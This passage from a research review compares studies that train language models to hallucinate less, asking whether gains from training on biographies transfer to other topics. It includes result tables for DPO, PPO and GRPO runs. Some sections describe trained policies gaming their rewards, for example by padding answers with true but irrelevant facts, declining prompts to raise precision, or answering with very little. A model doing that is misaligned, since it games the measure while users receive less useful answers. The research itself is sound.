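| Medical terms | 3.1 / 32.4 | 0.7 / 14.7 | 18.3 / 17.5 |

After training on biographies, Mistral declined 29% of requests about people but answered nearly every request about a plot. The version trained on plots declined 32% of plot requests. Its precision of 70.9% was therefore measured on fewer and probably easier titles than the biography-trained model's 59.7%, so the gap would likely narrow if both models answered the same prompts.

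Oddly, in the reverse direction, both models trained on plots declined over 40% of biographies, more than the models trained on biographies did. Unfamiliar names may be a clearer sign that the model lacks knowledge than unfamiliar film titles or medical terms. That fits most of the table, but it doesn't explain why medical training made Llama-2 decline a third of biographies and Mistral only 3%. Abstention rates after medical training also varied widely between runs.

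A model may have an internal signal that it lacks knowledge about a film, but that signal may not affect its answer. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) describes features inside Google's small Gemma 2 models that distinguish known from unknown sports players, songs, cities and films. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) reports a similar signal in four models for athletes, writers, musicians and cities. The signal at first transferred less well to cities, which had a different prompt template. The researchers then asked about cities and writers in the same neutral words, and traced the drop to the template rather than the type of entity.

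Prompt wording could matter in the same way here. Newman and colleagues asked for a "bio" of each person, a plot summary with no background, and an "expert-level paragraph" on each medical term with numerical details. Biography training might have taught the models to decline only when a prompt looks like a request for a biography. Using one template for all three domains would test this and would take few resources.

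### Reinforcement learning with a learned reward

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, came close to filling the gap left by the offline studies. They trained one policy on biographies alone and another on plots alone, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), an online reinforcement learning method older than GRPO. Checking every new answer with FActScore would have been too slow and expensive, so they trained a reward model to predict the result. The reward model started from Llama-2-7B, as the policies did, and relied on the knowledge stored in that model rather than looking anything up.

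Each true claim earned 2 points and each false one cost 3. A claim with probability p of being true therefore has an expected reward of

2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

which is positive only if p is above 0.6. Suppose the policy adds gold medals to the biographies of obscure botanists, and 30% of those claims are true. Each medal should then cost it 1.5 points on average. A reward model that puts the probability at 70% would award half a point instead, and the policy would learn to add more medals.

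Kang and colleagues found that standard reward models make this mistake. They trained one on answers from GPT-3.5, a stronger model, which included many true claims beyond Llama-2's knowledge. A reward model built on Llama-2 can't verify those claims, but it can learn that unfamiliar claims often get high scores. It then overrates answers about unfamiliar people and films.

The conservative reward model learned from Llama-2's own answers. Those answers are usually wrong when the topic is unfamiliar to Llama-2, so the reward model learned to associate unfamiliarity with low scores. On held-out prompts, it didn't overrate unfamiliar answers.

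| Training | Precision on biographies | Precision on plots |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 47% | 45% |
| PPO with standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| PPO with conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The two PPO policies wrote about the same number of true claims, so the conservative reward model's advantage came from fewer false ones. On *Sam and Friends*, an obscure title, the supervised model invented a yellow dog and an owner called Jimmy. The conservative policy wrote only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets.

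The researchers tested each policy only on its own task, with 5,000 new people for the biography policy and 4,795 new titles for the plot policy, and left more general tasks to future work. The study shows that online training on biographies can work in-domain, but it did not measure how much of the gain carries over to other kinds of entity.

Their theory is that a model faced with an unfamiliar prompt falls back on the kind of answer that did best on unfamiliar training examples. For biographies, this might be a bare statement of someone's profession, which is little use as a plot summary. The theory covers only prompts that resemble the training data in style, so it makes no firm prediction for new domains. The abstention results above suggest that a fallback learned from biographies doesn't automatically apply to films.

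The in-domain gains may also depend on very short answers. Kang and colleagues began with supervised training on the first sentence of each Wikipedia entry, and their model wrote just 2.7 claims per answer. In *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (2024), other researchers ran the published code on Llama-3-8B with answers of about 21 claims for people and 9 for medical entities. Precision was only slightly higher than with supervised training alone, at 33.2% versus 32.7% for people and 70.0% versus 69.9% for medical entities. The researchers attributed the weaker result to the longer answers.

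Those researchers' own method gives more reason to expect transfer. They first trained a small add-on to the model to store facts about invented people, then trained a second add-on to write biographies from those facts. They then removed the first add-on, leaving a model that had practised writing from stored knowledge but no longer held the invented facts. It reached 45.3% precision on real people. This suggests that a model can learn to stick to what it knows separately from learning any particular facts, a skill that ought to be useful beyond biographies. However, they trained and tested on each kind of entity separately, so they didn't measure whether the skill carries over from one kind to another.

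### People with Wikipedia pages are a narrow sample

These experiments covered different kinds of entity, such as people and film plots, but all of them used subjects that Wikipedia covers. Tian and colleagues chose people and medical conditions with Wikipedia pages because FActScore needed an article to check against. Newman and colleagues took their reference texts for all three domains from Wikipedia, and Kang and colleagues did the same for people and plots.

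WildHallucinations covers many kinds of entity that biographies leave out, from Nigeria and Crohn's disease to a Canon camera and a driving school. Zhao and colleagues compared eight models on entities with and without Wikipedia pages, counting an answer as correct only if it had no unsupported claims. All eight did worse on entities without pages, including two that could search the web. Models without search also did worse on rarer entities.

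Factual precision also varies with the type of entity. These scores are for four of the fifteen models and exclude prompts that a model declined.

| Model | People | Culture | Places | Computing | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 58.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% | 86.0% | 81.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.1% | 79.0% | 86.0% | 85.1% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 94.6% | 94.1% | 93.9% | 91.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94.4% | 93.8% | 92.8% | 93.6% | 91.9% |

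People were the hardest of these five types for 13 of the 15 models. Claude 3 Haiku, which abstained often, was one of the exceptions. Llama-3-8B's hallucination rate was 33% on people and 14% on places, so biography training has less than half as much error to remove on places, and a small gain there could still be a large share of the possible improvement.

The comparison between entity types is approximate. Easy claims such as "the University of Cambridge is a university" count as supported, and they may be more common for some types than for others. When Zhao and colleagues checked a sample by hand, they found that the scorer had mislabelled between a fifth and a quarter of the claims it marked unsupported.

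A training signal that needs no reference page could widen the sample of entities. The probe is one candidate, and Tian and colleagues tried another. Their method turns each claim into a question, asks the model that question 20 times and uses the consistency of its answers to estimate whether the claim is true. DPO with this signal raised Llama-2's precision from 70.1% to 84.6% on biographies and from 63.5% to 70.4% on medical questions, with training and testing in the same domain. Either signal could in principle score claims about a driving school, although a model can be consistently wrong about a subject it barely knows.

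WildHallucinations would work well for a direct test of models trained only on biographies, with results split by entity type and Wikipedia coverage. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses it as a test set, but for models trained online on broader prompts.

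## What have online reinforcement learning studies trained on, and where did accuracy improve?

Most online reinforcement learning studies trained models on general factual questions, and precision usually rose on long-answer tests, including biographies. Nobody seems to have published the reverse experiment, which would train a policy online on biographies alone, use a claim verifier's score as the reward, and test the policy on LongFact questions. Kang and colleagues came closest by training a policy only on biographies, but their reward came from a learned model and they tested the policy only on other biographies.

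The share of the gain from online biography training that carries over to open-domain questions is therefore unknown, and it can't be inferred from existing results in the opposite direction. In the offline FactTune experiment, medical training retained a larger share of its gain on biographies than biography training did on medical questions. Training on thousands of different questions is also more varied than training on one prompt in which only the name changes.

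Four teams trained models to write long answers on many subjects. Chen and colleagues, at Meta, had a language model write the training questions. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined LongFact-style questions, questions based on Wikipedia articles, and questions from ELI5, a collection drawn from the Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) reused the Meta questions. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 LongFact-style questions.

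Two other studies started from questions with short answers. *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) used HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used similar questions and added mathematics.

| Study | Training prompts | Main reward | Tests with long answers |
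|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Biographies alone, or plots alone | Learned model that predicts FActScore verdicts | The same kind as in training |
| Chen and colleagues | 4,000 model-written questions | VeriScore precision and a judge's preference | LongFact, FAVA, Alpaca-Fact, Biography, hard FactBench, hard FACTORY |
| Li and colleagues | About 13,000 questions from ELI5, LongFact-style and Wikipedia sets | Checklist of verified facts and a learned truthfulness score | Biography, LongWiki, LongFact, hard FACTORY |
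| Liu and Wang | The Meta prompts | Supported claims, minus a cost for every claim | LongFact, Biography, FactBench, FactRBench |
| Prasad and colleagues | LongFact++ | Probes that read the model's activations | LongFact-style questions |
| Wen and colleagues | 10,000 HotpotQA questions | Truth and informativeness of each claim, judged by the policy itself | Biography, plus two question-answering sets |
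| Xie and colleagues (FARCA) | HotpotQA, a similar set, and mathematics | Support for each fact in the model's reasoning | None |

### Model-written questions at Meta

Chen and colleagues first asked a language model to pick the factual questions out of WildChat, but too many poor ones got through, so they had Llama 4 write new questions. Each request included four real WildChat prompts, to make the new questions resemble what people ask, and two LongFact questions from outside the test set, to make them require factual answers. This produced 7,000 questions on subjects such as how saltwater barriers protect aquifers and how credit card companies calculate interest.

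The policy was Llama 3.1 8B. It first learned from 3,000 of the questions by imitation. The model wrote ten answers to each, with a passage of reasoning before every answer, and the researchers kept the one with the highest precision as the example to copy. The other 4,000 questions were for GRPO, with four new answers to each. With S supported claims out of T in total, the reward was

reward = S / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μW

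where W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the untrained model's own, and 0 if it doesn't. The judge was the untrained Llama itself. Answers in the wrong format got −1.

The second term rewards detail, but the researchers set its weight, λ, to 0 for the main model and used a μ of 0.1. The invented biography of Ilse Varnholt, with six supported claims out of eight, would score 6/9, or 0.67, and 0.77 if the judge preferred it. The one-claim answer "Varnholt was a botanist" would score only 0.5 on the first term, despite its perfect precision, while ten supported claims out of ten would score 0.91. The researchers added 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but this also penalizes very short answers, which may partly explain why the number of supported claims rose without any direct reward for detail.

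| Test | Precision before | Precision after | Share of errors removed | Supported claims before | Supported claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0% | 79.4% | 48.5% | 36.8 | 37.2 |
| FAVA | 48.3% | 70.3% | 42.6% | 30.7 | 30.8 |
| Alpaca-Fact | 60.2% | 79.7% | 49.0% | 30.7 | 36.9 |
| Biography | 25.9% | 47.1% | 28.6% | 10.3 | 14.8 |
| FactBench, hard | 53.3% | 77.1% | 51.0% | 28.3 | 34.3 |
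| FACTORY, hard | 22.2% | 54.8% | 41.9% | 7.8 | 20.2 |

Accuracy rose slightly more on Biography (21.2 points) than on LongFact (19.4 points). But errors fell by nearly half on LongFact and by less than a third on Biography, where over half of the trained policy's claims still had no support. The training questions were also modeled on LongFact's own questions, so Biography is the harder test of transfer.

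Distance from the training questions can't be the whole explanation, because errors fell by 42% on the hard FACTORY questions, where precision started even lower. The Biography set includes many obscure people, and an eight-billion-parameter model may know too little about them for this kind of training to help much. Detail did improve on biographies, where the number of supported claims rose by 44%, compared with 1% on LongFact.

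How far Biography is from the training questions depends on how many of those questions were about people. Chen and colleagues print eight randomly chosen questions, and none names a person. This is weak evidence that the training set has no questions about people, because even if 30% were about people, a random sample of eight would include none of them about one time in 17. The full set is public, so a count could determine the actual share.

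In one example, the question was about Bellevue Hospital in New York. The untrained model listed the philosopher W. V. O. Quine among the hospital's psychiatrists and made up a figure for annual emergency visits. The trained policy left out the list of notable people and called the emergency department one of the city's busiest, without giving a figure. It also wrote some filler, such as that the hospital had "undergone significant transformations".

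Filler is a minor form of a more serious problem, which is that a claim verifier checks whether a claim is true but not whether it is relevant to the question. In an early experiment, a policy answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by calling him an immigration attorney and then listing many correct facts about immigration law. When the researchers rewarded precision alone, average precision over the six tests rose from 45.0% to 69.7%, but the win rate, with GPT-4o as the judge, was only 43.5%. A small extra reward for detail raised precision to 74.5%, the highest of any version, but it lowered the win rate to 36.9%, and the extra claims were often true but irrelevant.

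The main model had a precision of 68.1% and a win rate of 54.4%. The question about Wildes is the kind of prompt the Biography set contains, so padding could in principle explain part of the gain on that set. The main model's win rate on Biography was 59.8%, which makes this explanation less likely.

### Rewarding coverage as well as truth

Li and colleagues, at Baidu, wanted to avoid a different failure, in which a policy becomes more precise by leaving out things it knows. Their method, KLCF, does all the looking up before reinforcement learning begins:

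1. The base model answers each training question eight times.
2. A second model splits the answers into claims, and a verifier checks them against a copy of Wikipedia from July 2025.
3. The supported claims, after the removal of duplicates and trivia, become a checklist of about 11 facts for each question.
4. Supported and refuted claims together train a reward model to judge whether a claim is true without looking it up.

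Each new answer then gets three scores. Recall is the share of the checklist that the answer covers correctly. Checklist precision is the share it gets right among the checklist facts it addresses. The truthfulness score is the reward model's average over all the claims. The best version gave recall and checklist precision a weight of a quarter each and truthfulness a half, with smaller terms for style, format and length. If the checklist had ten facts about Varnholt, and an answer got six right, contradicted one and omitted three, its recall would be 0.6 and its checklist precision 0.86. With a truthfulness score of 0.8, the weighted sum of the three would be 0.76.

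The researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and compared KLCF's precision with that of GRPO on a FActScore reward. LongWiki is a set of questions generated from Wikipedia articles.

| Training | Biographies | LongWiki | LongFact | FACTORY, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, with ten examples in the prompt | 46.8% | 43.5% | 68.5% | 30.2% |
| GRPO with FActScore reward | 54.8% | 47.3% | 69.0% | 31.8% |
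| GRPO with KLCF reward | 61.2% | 55.2% | 70.4% | 35.0% |

KLCF showed the opposite pattern from Meta's results. It removed 27% of the errors in biographies but only 6% of those on LongFact, although its training set included more than 4,000 LongFact-style questions. On LongFact, the policy seems to have improved more in how much it said than in accuracy. Recall, measured against a target of 64 supported claims, rose from 0.61 to 0.78. The training set may also have included some questions about people, because some of its questions were based on Wikipedia, which has many biographical articles.

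Much of the gain on biographies also comes from starting with a base model, which has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the chat version, scored 61.1% on biographies without factuality training, almost exactly what KLCF achieved from the base model. When Li and colleagues applied KLCF to the chat version, precision rose to 65.0% on biographies and from 78.8% to 80.8% on LongFact. This removed about a tenth of the errors on each test, which is probably a better estimate of what factuality training would add to a model that people use.

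The gain on biographies depended heavily on the reward. With the same training questions and base model, a policy rewarded only for the checklist reached 48.8% precision on biographies, while one rewarded only for truthfulness reached 69.6%. On LongFact, the two scored 67.2% and 79.3%. The truthfulness-only policy was more precise, but its LongFact win rate was 36.8%, compared with 95.0% for the checklist-only policy. Because the reward alone changed precision on biographies by about 21 points, it is risky to attribute a difference in transfer between two studies to their training prompts.

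### From short questions to biographies

The experiment by Wen and colleagues is a clearer test of transfer because HotpotQA questions differ from biography prompts in form and length. Their method, RLFH, trains the policy with PPO and uses the policy itself to verify its claims. The policy compares each claim with Wikipedia passages and assigns one of five labels, from correct to wrong, with separate labels for hedged claims. It also rates how informative each claim is, to discourage empty answers. The reward for a claim goes to the token where that claim ends, so a single false date doesn't count against a whole paragraph.

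Both models gained more points on biographies, which they hadn't trained on, than on HotpotQA. The third test, SQuADv2, is another set of questions about Wikipedia articles.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after | Qwen2.5-7B before | Qwen2.5-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 65.2% | 71.4% | 63.4% | 65.1% |
| SQuADv2 | 77.7% | 78.6% | 81.3% | 83.0% |
| Biography | 48.7% | 55.8% | 46.7% | 52.3% |
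| Biography prompts answered | 84% | 79% | 73% | 59% |

The last row complicates the result because precision counts only the prompts that a model answers, so Qwen's whole gain on biographies could have come from abstention. If its biographies of the people on whom it was least accurate had averaged 23% precision, declining to write them would have raised its average from 46.7% to 52.3% with no other change. An average of 23% is plausible, since ChatGPT's precision on the most obscure people was 16%.

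The biographies Llama stopped writing can't fully explain its gain in accuracy. Even if every claim in them had been false, dropping them would have raised its average only to 51.8%, four points below its actual score. The number of correct facts in its average biography barely changed, from 17.6 to 17.3, while the number of incorrect ones fell from 12.5 to 11.0. Training on HotpotQA therefore appears to have made Llama's biographies more accurate, though only by a few points.

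Wen and colleagues also varied the reward while keeping the questions fixed. Llama's precision on biographies was 51.6% with one combined reward for the whole response, 52.0% with a reward for each sentence and 55.8% with a reward for each claim. Replacing the policy's own judgments with those of a fixed Qwen2.5-7B raised precision slightly, to 57.1%, and the policy answered 96% of the prompts, but its biographies shrank to 6.8 correct facts each. The two policies therefore reached similar precision on an unfamiliar task in different ways, one by declining more often and the other by writing very little about each person.

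FARCA refines the idea of rewarding single claims by giving less weight in training to verdicts that probably don't rest on the evidence. To find them, Xie and colleagues remove the most relevant sentences from the evidence, run the verifier again and measure how much each verdict changes. In a pilot with three verifiers, the verdicts that changed most were also the most accurate. This method could make any claim-based reward less noisy. However, the researchers trained on question answering and mathematics and tested factuality on question-answering sets such as SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, so the work doesn't show whether the benefit extends to biographies or other long answers.

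### Probes in place of a claim verifier

Looking up every claim during training is expensive. Prasad and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated that scoring 300 training steps with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and web search would have cost about $344,000. They used probes instead and spent about $3,800. They first had Gemini label claims from answers by Gemma 3 12B, a smaller Google model, then trained the probes to predict those labels from Gemma's activations.

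The policy in this study learned to repair its own answers, a different skill from those learned in the other studies. One pair of probes locates claims in the policy's answer and flags the likely hallucinations. The policy then keeps, retracts or corrects each flagged claim, and a second pair of probes scores the retractions and corrections. Those scores are multiplied by the untrained model's ratings of whether each repair is readable and on topic.

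The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model on LongFact-style questions. About 35 of the 58 points came from inserting repairs into the answer while the policy was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. Another 13 came from the repairs themselves, and only 10 came from the policy writing better first drafts unaided. For this result, the system had to generate 32 candidate repairs for each flagged claim and choose the best.

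The 10% improvement should be compared with Meta's 48.5% reduction in LongFact errors, although the models and scorers differ. The reward never scored first drafts, so this smaller improvement is a side effect of learning to make repairs. The number of checkable claims per answer stayed at about 63, so the improvement did not come from saying less.

This was an in-domain result. A policy trained with probes on LongFact-style claims could lose some of its benefit on other subjects, as the probe filter lost some of its advantage in the experiments by Newman and colleagues.

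### How much did the online step add?

Policies trained online usually went through an offline stage first, and that stage accounts for some of the transfer. At Meta, imitation training alone raised precision from 60.0% to 75.1% on LongFact and from 25.9% to 36.5% on Biography. This was more than three-quarters of the final gain on LongFact and half of it on Biography.

Chen and colleagues also trained a version with DPO instead of online GRPO, using the same 4,000 questions after the same imitation stage. The DPO model's precision was almost identical to the GRPO model's, at 79.7% against 79.4% on LongFact and 46.6% against 47.1% on Biography. Its answers were lower in quality, with an average win rate of 37.8% compared with 54.4% for GRPO, and they contained fewer supported claims. Some of this difference may come from the reward, because the DPO pairs reflected only precision, while the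 GRPO reward also included the judge's preference.

Li and colleagues compared offline training (DPO) with online training (GRPO) using the same reward, and found a larger advantage for online training when that reward was FActScore. They started from a Qwen model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Its precision on biographies rose from 48.7% to 53.0% with DPO and to 57.6% with GRPO. With the KLCF reward, the two methods were nearly level, at 54.9% and 55.7%.

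Liu and Wang report scores after every stage of CURE, a longer pipeline, so it is easier to see what each stage contributed. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to list its claims and give each one a confidence between 0 and 1, so that it could leave doubtful claims out of the final answer.

| Stage | Kind of training | LongFact | Biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | | 74.5% | 45.7% |
| Imitation | Offline | 85.1% | 51.5% |
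| GRPO for relevant, checkable claims | Online | 83.7% | 49.2% |
| DPO for accurate confidence | Offline | 89.8% | 64.7% |
| GRPO for supported claims | Online | 90.2% | 65.9% |

The two online stages changed precision on biographies by −2.3 and +1.2 points, while the DPO stage added 15.5. In the DPO stage, both answers in a pair made the same claims, but the better one had its confidence corrected to match the verifier's verdicts. The last stage added 0.4 for each supported claim and subtracted 0.6 for each unsupported one, so a claim was worth making only if it had more than a 60% chance of being true. The biography experiment by Kang and colleagues had the same threshold.

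DPO made the policy better at distinguishing its correct claims from its incorrect ones. On biographies, the chance that a correct claim got a higher confidence than an incorrect one rose from 0.618 to 0.688. The untrained model's token probabilities already scored 0.691 on this measure, so the training may have taught the model to state and act on information it already had about which claims about people were likely to be correct, more than it improved that information. The model learned this without training on biographies, so the skill looks like a good candidate for transfer.

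The paper's headline 39.9% improvement over the Meta model on Biography is not a fair comparison, because the two models were scored differently. Liu and Wang took the Meta model's 47.1% from the original paper, where the untrained Llama scored 25.9%. Under their own scoring, the same untrained Llama scored 45.7%. They also checked the claims that CURE lists instead of using VeriScore to extract claims from its prose. Compared with the untrained Llama under their scoring, CURE removed 37% of the errors on Biography and 62% on LongFact. These reductions are larger than Meta's, but biographies again improved less than questions resembling the training set.

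### The same rewards on different models

*Only Say What You Know* compares rewards across models most directly. The researchers trained several models online with the Meta reward and with a binary reward, which is 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction in the answer and 0 otherwise. The scores below are F1, so they can't be compared with the precision figures above. The averages cover Alpaca-Fact, Biography, FactBench, FACTORY and FAVA.

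| Model | Biography, untrained | Biography, Meta reward | Biography, binary reward | Average, untrained | Average, Meta reward | Average, binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.18 | 54.99 | 55.66 | 61.51 | 67.95 | 68.10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.27 | 32.00 | 32.43 | 60.60 | 59.93 | 59.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.90 | 40.04 | 40.05 | 65.63 | 65.16 | 65.76 |
| Qwen3-14B | 43.47 | 47.66 | 46.50 | 67.49 | 69.15 | 68.48 |

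Accuracy gains varied greatly by model but hardly at all between the two rewards. Llama gained more than six points on average, while the two smaller Qwen3 models gained almost nothing, and Qwen3-4B got worse at biographies. All three Qwen3 models also did slightly worse on FACTORY under both rewards.

This makes it hard to generalize from the Meta experiment, which trained only Llama 3.1 8B. One possible explanation is that Llama had to learn to reason before answering, whereas the Qwen3 models already did so. If so, some of the apparent gain from factuality rewards may come simply from reasoning about facts.

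The paper's own method did better on every model. It is supervised, so it belongs with the offline evidence, but the paper tested it out of domain on biographies. The researchers took 5,000 ELI5 questions and used VeriScore to check each step of a model's reasoning. GPT-5 then rewrote the answers to remove anything that depended on an unreliable step. The model learned to label its own steps as reliable or unreliable and to answer from the reliable ones.

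All four models improved most on the biography test, where F1 rose by 3.8 points for Qwen3-4B and by 9.8 to 12.9 points for the others. ELI5 questions typically ask why or how something happens, so a model can evidently get much better at biographies by training on a quite different kind of question. Nobody has tested whether training on biographies would improve answers to ELI5 questions as much.

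## Do the gains hold on questions from real users?

Factuality training can make answers to real users' questions more accurate, at least when the training prompts are broad. Chen and colleagues trained a policy on model-written questions, and its hallucination rate fell by about half on both Alpaca-Fact and the hard FactBench prompts. Nobody appears to have tested a biography-trained policy on unfiltered user traffic, or even on those two filtered samples of users' prompts, so it is unknown whether training on biographies alone would help as much.

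### What changes when users write the prompts

Many users aren't asking for facts. Lin and colleagues used a language model to classify 3,200 instructions from Open Assistant, a public collection of human-written chatbot conversations, and it labeled 1,013 of them factual. It also labeled about 30% of AlpacaEval factual. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues used a looser test, whether a Google search could verify the answer, and 46% of the prompts they classified passed. By either test, a claim verifier could check little in the answers to most of these prompts.

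A factual question may need an answer that includes more than facts. Someone choosing a graphics card wants specifications, a recommendation and perhaps installation instructions. FactBench's scorer therefore labels each part of an answer as a fact, claim, instruction, disclaimer, question or some other type, and checks only the facts and claims. Claims can be hard to judge. "The RTX 3060 has a memory bandwidth of 360 Gbps" is easy to look up, but whether the difference from another card is "relatively small" depends on what the buyer needs.

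Relevance also matters more for users' questions than for biographies. Almost any true statement about a person could go in their biography, but a true statement about graphics cards may not help a user choose one.

### FLAME and the move beyond biographies

FLAME (Lin et al., 2024) was an early attempt to deal with this variety. It began with a pilot study on biographies using Llama-2 7B, with 500 people for training and 183 for testing. The model wrote much more accurate biographies when it was given retrieved Wikipedia passages, so these biographies looked like good training material. The researchers compared them with biographies the model had written without the passages.

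| Training | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, writing from memory | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| None, with retrieved passages | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Imitating its own answers | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Imitating answers based on retrieved passages | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, own answers ranked by FActScore | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, retrieval-based answers preferred to its own | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

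Models trained on the more accurate material were less accurate. Lin and colleagues attributed this to unfamiliar facts in the retrieved passages, and Newman and colleagues later gave the same explanation for Wikipedia text. The model had learned to write as if it had passages to consult, but it had none at test time. Ranking the model's own answers avoided this problem but raised precision by only 2.5 points.

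All of these results are in-domain. What the researchers carried over to general instructions was the lesson about training data, and they trained a new model, Llama-2 70B, to apply it. Standard training had two stages. The model first imitated human answers to the Open Assistant instructions, then went through DPO on pairs ranked by how well they followed instructions. FLAME changed both stages, but only for instructions that the classifier had marked as factual:

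- In the imitation stage, answers sampled from the model before any fine-tuning replaced the human ones. Creative and other non-factual instructions kept their human answers.
- In the DPO stage, the model wrote four answers to each prompt. The most and least precise of them became an extra training pair, unless they differed too much in how well they followed the instruction.

The table gives factual precision. The win rates are against the model with both standard stages, whose own win rate is 50% by definition.

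| Training of Llama-2 70B | Biography | Alpaca-Fact | FAVA | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard imitation | 44.7% | 38.6% | 54.4% | 27.1% |
| Standard imitation and DPO | 42.3% | 41.6% | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| FLAME imitation | 49.5% | 41.4% | 54.2% | 29.1% |
| FLAME imitation and DPO | 47.9% | 48.7% | 58.9% | 51.2% |

Compared with standard training, the full method raised precision by 5.6 points on Biography, 7.1 on Alpaca-Fact and 6.0 on FAVA. The average Alpaca-Fact answer also had more supported claims (24.1, up from 22.9) and fewer unsupported ones (25.5, down from 34.6). Amatya and colleagues later reproduced the accuracy gain on biographies, but not the finding that the method did not reduce helpfulness.

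The two training stages helped with different tests. Replacing human answers with the model's own, the pilot's main lesson, added 4.8 points on Biography and 2.8 on Alpaca-Fact but nothing on FAVA. Most of the improvement on Alpaca-Fact and FAVA, the two broader tests, came from DPO, which slightly lowered precision on biographies. A training choice that works well for biographies may therefore help less with general questions, even when the model trains on them.

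FLAME's tests were also fairly close to its training data. Some of the FAVA prompts come from Open Assistant, and the classifier that selected the factual training instructions also selected the Alpaca-Fact test set. Factual questions that the classifier tends to miss would be absent from both the training instructions and the test set. Another Llama model, rather than users, wrote the roughly 20,000 instructions for DPO.

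### How researchers pick out factual prompts

FLAME classified each user's question with a single yes-or-no prompt about whether answering it required factual knowledge from Wikipedia. The model output yes for "Please give me a brief history of coffee" and no for a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. It also output yes for a request to solve a cubic equation step by step, although a claim verifier can do little to check that kind of answer.

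Even this rough sorting raised the win rate. When Lin and colleagues applied factuality DPO to every instruction instead of only the factual ones, the win rate fell from 51.7% to 46.8%, although precision on biographies rose from 45.0% to 46.8%. These models started from standard imitation training. The extra reward for accuracy on stories and opinions apparently made the answers less useful. The researchers also tried sorting individual sentences, so that the verifier would skip phrases such as "Of course." That lowered precision on biographies to 42.9%, probably because the sentence classifier made too many mistakes.

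Chen and colleagues gave up on a similar filter for WildChat, but *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* filtered the same conversations by using GPT-4.1 to judge whether the recorded answer to each prompt contained verifiable facts. This can be easier than judging whether the prompt calls for them. The paper then used that answer as a Google query, saved up to ten web pages, and dropped any prompt with fewer than three.

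The second filter probably removed many questions about obscure or private matters, for which the web has little evidence. The first is hard to assess because its exact criteria are unclear. The appendix figure that should show the instructions to GPT-4.1 instead repeats the prompt for verifying claims.

### Binary RAR: one error and the answer earns nothing

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* is the main study of online reinforcement learning on real users' factual questions. Its method, Binary RAR (for "retrieval-augmented reward"), scores each answer as a whole instead of splitting it into claims. A search over the saved web pages finds the eight passages most relevant to the answer, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, checks the answer against them. The answer earns the full reward of 1 only if the model finds no contradiction.

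Suppose the saved pages confirm six of the eight claims about Ilse Varnholt, the invented botanist, and never mention her gold medal. VeriScore would give the biography 0.75, but Binary RAR would give it 1 because the pages contradict nothing in it. If the pages put her birth in 1893 instead of 1891, VeriScore's precision would fall to 0.63 and the binary reward to 0. The binary reward therefore penalizes demonstrable errors more than VeriScore does, and claims nobody can check less. This suits answers that mix facts with advice, since web pages rarely contradict advice, but it also lets through invented claims about subjects that the pages barely cover.

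An answer of "I don't know" also earns 1, so a policy could earn full reward by saying almost nothing. Longer answers are riskier under this reward because they have more chances to include an error. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with 14 claims is free of errors 49% of the time, and one with 30 claims only 21%. A penalty for drifting from the original model discourages the policy from saying too little. When the researchers cut this penalty to a third in one experiment, the policy wrote short, uninformative answers.

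Training used GRPO, with eight answers to each prompt. If all eight contain an error, they all score 0, so their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. It can learn only when at least one answer avoids error by being right, being cautious or declining.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B. The table gives hallucination rates. For the two short-answer tests, this rate is the percentage of all questions the model answered wrongly. PopQA has questions about well-known and obscure entities, and GPQA has graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

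| Model and training | Biography | WildHallucinations | PopQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 76.2% | 47.6% | 71.2% | 50.0% |
| Offline DPO | 66.9% | 39.8% | 65.2% | 49.1% |
| Online, VeriScore reward | 51.7% | 29.5% | 43.6% | 41.1% |
| Online, binary reward | 45.8% | 29.2% | 26.8% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 81.9% | 50.5% | 82.2% | 55.1% |
| Offline DPO | 73.4% | 43.9% | 82.6% | 54.5% |
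| Online, VeriScore reward | 61.1% | 32.6% | 73.0% | 51.3% |
| Online, binary reward | 46.5% | 28.9% | 46.6% | 37.3% |

The paper gives Qwen3-8B's starting error rate on long answers as 76.2% in one place and 61.9% in another. The 76.2% is for Biography alone, although the introduction presents it as the figure for long-form generation. The 61.9% is the average of Biography and WildHallucinations, and the 39.3% reduction in the abstract refers to this average. The abstract also reports 44.4% and 21.7% fewer wrong answers on PopQA and GPQA, but those are percentage points. Relative to the original error rates, the reductions are 62% and 43%.

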